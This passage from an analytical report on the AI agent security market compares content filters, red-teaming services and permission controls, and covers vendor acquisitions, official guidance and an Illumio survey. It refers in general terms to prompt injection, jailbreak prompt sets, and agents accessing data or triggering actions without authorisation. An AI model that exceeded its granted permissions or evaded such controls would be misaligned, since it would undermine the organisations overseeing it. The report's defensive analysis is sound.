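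Sellers of access controls can cite impressive numbers too. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026), which draws on a report by the investor DataTribe, includes the claim that limiting agents to least privilege cut the rate of security incidents from more than two thirds to below 20%. Companies that restrict their agents carefully may be careful in other ways, so the figure doesn't show how much the restrictions helped. Sellers could still advertise it, so access controls' lack of a catch rate is a fairly weak explanation for the shortage of products that enforce rules.

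### How red-teaming could create demand for filters

Schulhoff offers another explanation, based on how vendors find customers. In this account, the security chief of a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and contacts an AI security vendor. The vendor runs automated red-teaming against the company's models and shows that they can be made to give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. The worried security chief asks for a solution, and the company signs a large contract for a guardrail that the vendor says will catch almost every attack.

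Schulhoff calls this example "somewhat speculative" and doesn't identify any sale that happened this way. The argument depends on the claim that automated red-teaming always finds something, whichever model or defence the customer uses. If every system fails the test, the customer can't tell from a failure whether its own system is unusually weak or how much harm the failure could cause. A chatbot that can only write an offensive sentence and an agent that can make an unauthorised payment would both fail.

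There is good evidence that vendors sell the test and the filter together. The manual for Cisco's AI Defense product covers red-teaming, guardrails and data loss prevention. Gartner's *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* defines the market as a combination of security testing, exposure management and runtime defence. Berthoty describes Pillar Security's product as finding a customer's AI applications, testing them, and then protecting them as they run. But this doesn't prove that vendors use the test mainly to sell the filter. A customer who learns about a weakness will want to fix it, so an honest vendor would also have good reason to offer both.

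The kind of test matters more. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real AI system behaves or can only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Such prompts mostly find cases where a model produces text it shouldn't, and a content filter is an obvious response.

Schulhoff instead recommends testing the connections between models and other software for problems such as poorly restricted data and code that runs outside a sandbox. Such a test could have found the overly broad default role in AgentCore. The right response would have been to narrow the role, which would not have required a filter vendor's product.

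Products that only diagnose problems are also common outside AI security. *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Andy Ellis on security products in general: tools that only show how bad things are were "frustratingly plentiful" at the conference.

### Who controls the agent's software

Outside security companies can't easily change how an agent works. In the public cases described earlier, most of the fixes had to come from the platform's owner, such as Salesforce or AWS.

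A security start-up can't add provenance labels inside another company's orchestration layer without that company's help, but it can often access the text going in and out. This probably pushed start-ups towards filters, though none of the evidence shows it directly.

Berthoty also reports that in 2025 it was unclear how much security OpenAI and Anthropic would build into their own products. Berthoty compares this with the early days of cloud computing, when security companies hesitated over what to build because AWS might soon offer the same thing. A filter that works with any model would have been a safer product for a start-up than one that depended on a single developer's software.

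Outside companies now have more ways to check an agent's actions. A gateway can inspect each call an agent makes through MCP, and Cerbos uses a hook in Claude Code to check every tool use before it happens. Products that check tool calls have become more common as these connections have spread, which is what we would expect if companies had focused on text partly because they lacked access to actions. The growing use of agents also contributed to this change.

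### How the market changed in 2025 and 2026

Large security companies bought many of the start-ups that sold filters or red-teaming. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes free guidance on AI security, listed five former sponsors that larger companies had acquired by March 2026. The last two rows of the table come from Berthoty and from Prompt Security's map.

| Start-up | Buyer | What the buyer was already known for |
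|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler | Network security gateways |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Security software for computers and servers |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Managing and protecting web traffic |
| Lakera | Check Point | Firewalls |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Security software for computers and servers |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls |
| Acuvity | Proofpoint | Email security |

These buyers already had products in their customers' networks or on their computers, so they can offer a filter as an extra feature. That should put filters in front of more agents. It also makes it harder for an independent company to sell only a filter, which gives vendors a reason to offer something broader.

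Some companies that sell filters now warn against relying on them alone. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) says that doing so creates a false sense of security, and tells companies to remove unnecessary permissions and enforce fine-grained access controls. The post goes on to recommend Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS, a platform that combines runtime monitoring with red-teaming and control of permissions, so the warning helps sell a larger product. The warning is still right, given how badly filters have done against adaptive attacks.

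Investors have also moved towards agents. According to Help Net Security, AI security was the largest category of seed investment in cybersecurity in the second quarter of 2026, with close to a quarter of the deals. All but one of the companies in that category focused on securing agents. Seed deals reflect what investors expect customers to buy, and those expectations may be wrong.

Several of the new products manage identities and access. Frontegg, which already sold login and access software, built agen.co to control agents' access to applications and MCP servers. Aembit, which previously managed identities for ordinary software, made its version for agents generally available in April 2026. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from the large identity company Okta, recommends that organisations find out where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do, none of which a content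 filter would show.

Platform companies have also begun to supply enforcement. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, and Baran notes that Microsoft has also released an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit for securing agents as they run. Developers who use these tools can enforce rules inside the orchestration layer, where an outside filter company has little access.

Start-ups offer their own versions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* includes a company's description of Symbiont, software that runs agents and sends every proposed action through a gate. The gate blocks anything the organisation's policy doesn't allow, and can change an action or refer it to a person. It receives only structured data about the action, which keeps out an attacker's persuasive wording, and the company says prompt injection therefore can't reach the policy decision. As with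 Progent, though, the protection still depends on how much the policy allows.

Software Analyst's *The Convergence of AI and Data Security* describes vendors racing to combine data security, identity governance and runtime enforcement in single products. A company that buys such a product for its filter may also get some control over permissions, but someone still has to set them.

The move towards securing agents is therefore only partly about enforcing rules. Sagetap's buyers most often requested policy enforcement and guardrails, an inventory of AI systems, and monitoring of agents' behaviour. An inventory can show the security team an agent it didn't know about, and monitoring can show that an agent has done something unusual, but neither limits what the agent can do.

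### What official guidance asks for

Public bodies generally recommend much more than filtering text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises treating a model as a confusable deputy, which implies limiting the model's authority. The centre has also warned, according to Palo Alto Networks, that guardrails are not a silver bullet.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists risks and mitigations specific to agents, alongside the project's better-known list for applications built on language models. OWASP is an independent body and not a regulator, so its lists are advice. It also depends partly on industry sponsors. In September 2026, the project announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation and named F5, which had bought CalypsoAI, among its new sponsors (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Sponsorship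 doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is relevant to readers who use OWASP's directory of security products.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s general AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company could use them to find its agents, assess what they might damage and decide who is responsible for them. The functions alone don't determine which permissions an agent should have.

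Baran points out that the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires event logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, and argues that authorisation software can provide both. A record of each permitted or refused action would help with logging, but human oversight also needs somebody with the time and knowledge to intervene. A content filter's log would be less useful because it covers suspicious text and may leave out the actions the agent took.

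### What companies say about their own controls

An Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, published in October 2026, suggests companies are giving agents authority faster than they are setting limits. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% said their organisations now let AI make some decisions that required human approval a year ago. Only 49% said they could fully see and audit every action an agent takes. Zorz adds that 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, so many organisations have a general view of their AI but can't trace each action.

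Around a quarter of respondents reported each of these problems in the past year: an agent or tool connected to systems without security approval, AI accessed data it shouldn't have reached, and AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action. These can happen without any malicious text, so a filter that looks for injected instructions might not detect them.

Respondents seemed to favour limits in principle, with 69% agreeing that restricting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only 25% chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular option. Guardrails, containment from outside and human oversight were near the top.

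This gap is useful to Illumio, whose products restrict access, and it is smaller than it looks. Zorz describes guardrails in this survey as instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, so the survey doesn't measure how many companies use content filters. Containment from outside also limits an agent's reach. Because respondents could name only two controls, some of the other 75% may have a list of permitted actions but consider it less important.

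The survey is therefore weak evidence that companies prefer scanning text to enforcing rules. The 49% figure is more informative, even allowing for the sponsor's interest, because an incomplete record of agents' actions makes every approach harder. Without a complete record, a company can't reliably base its rules on what its agents have done, and it may never find out which attacks its filter missed.
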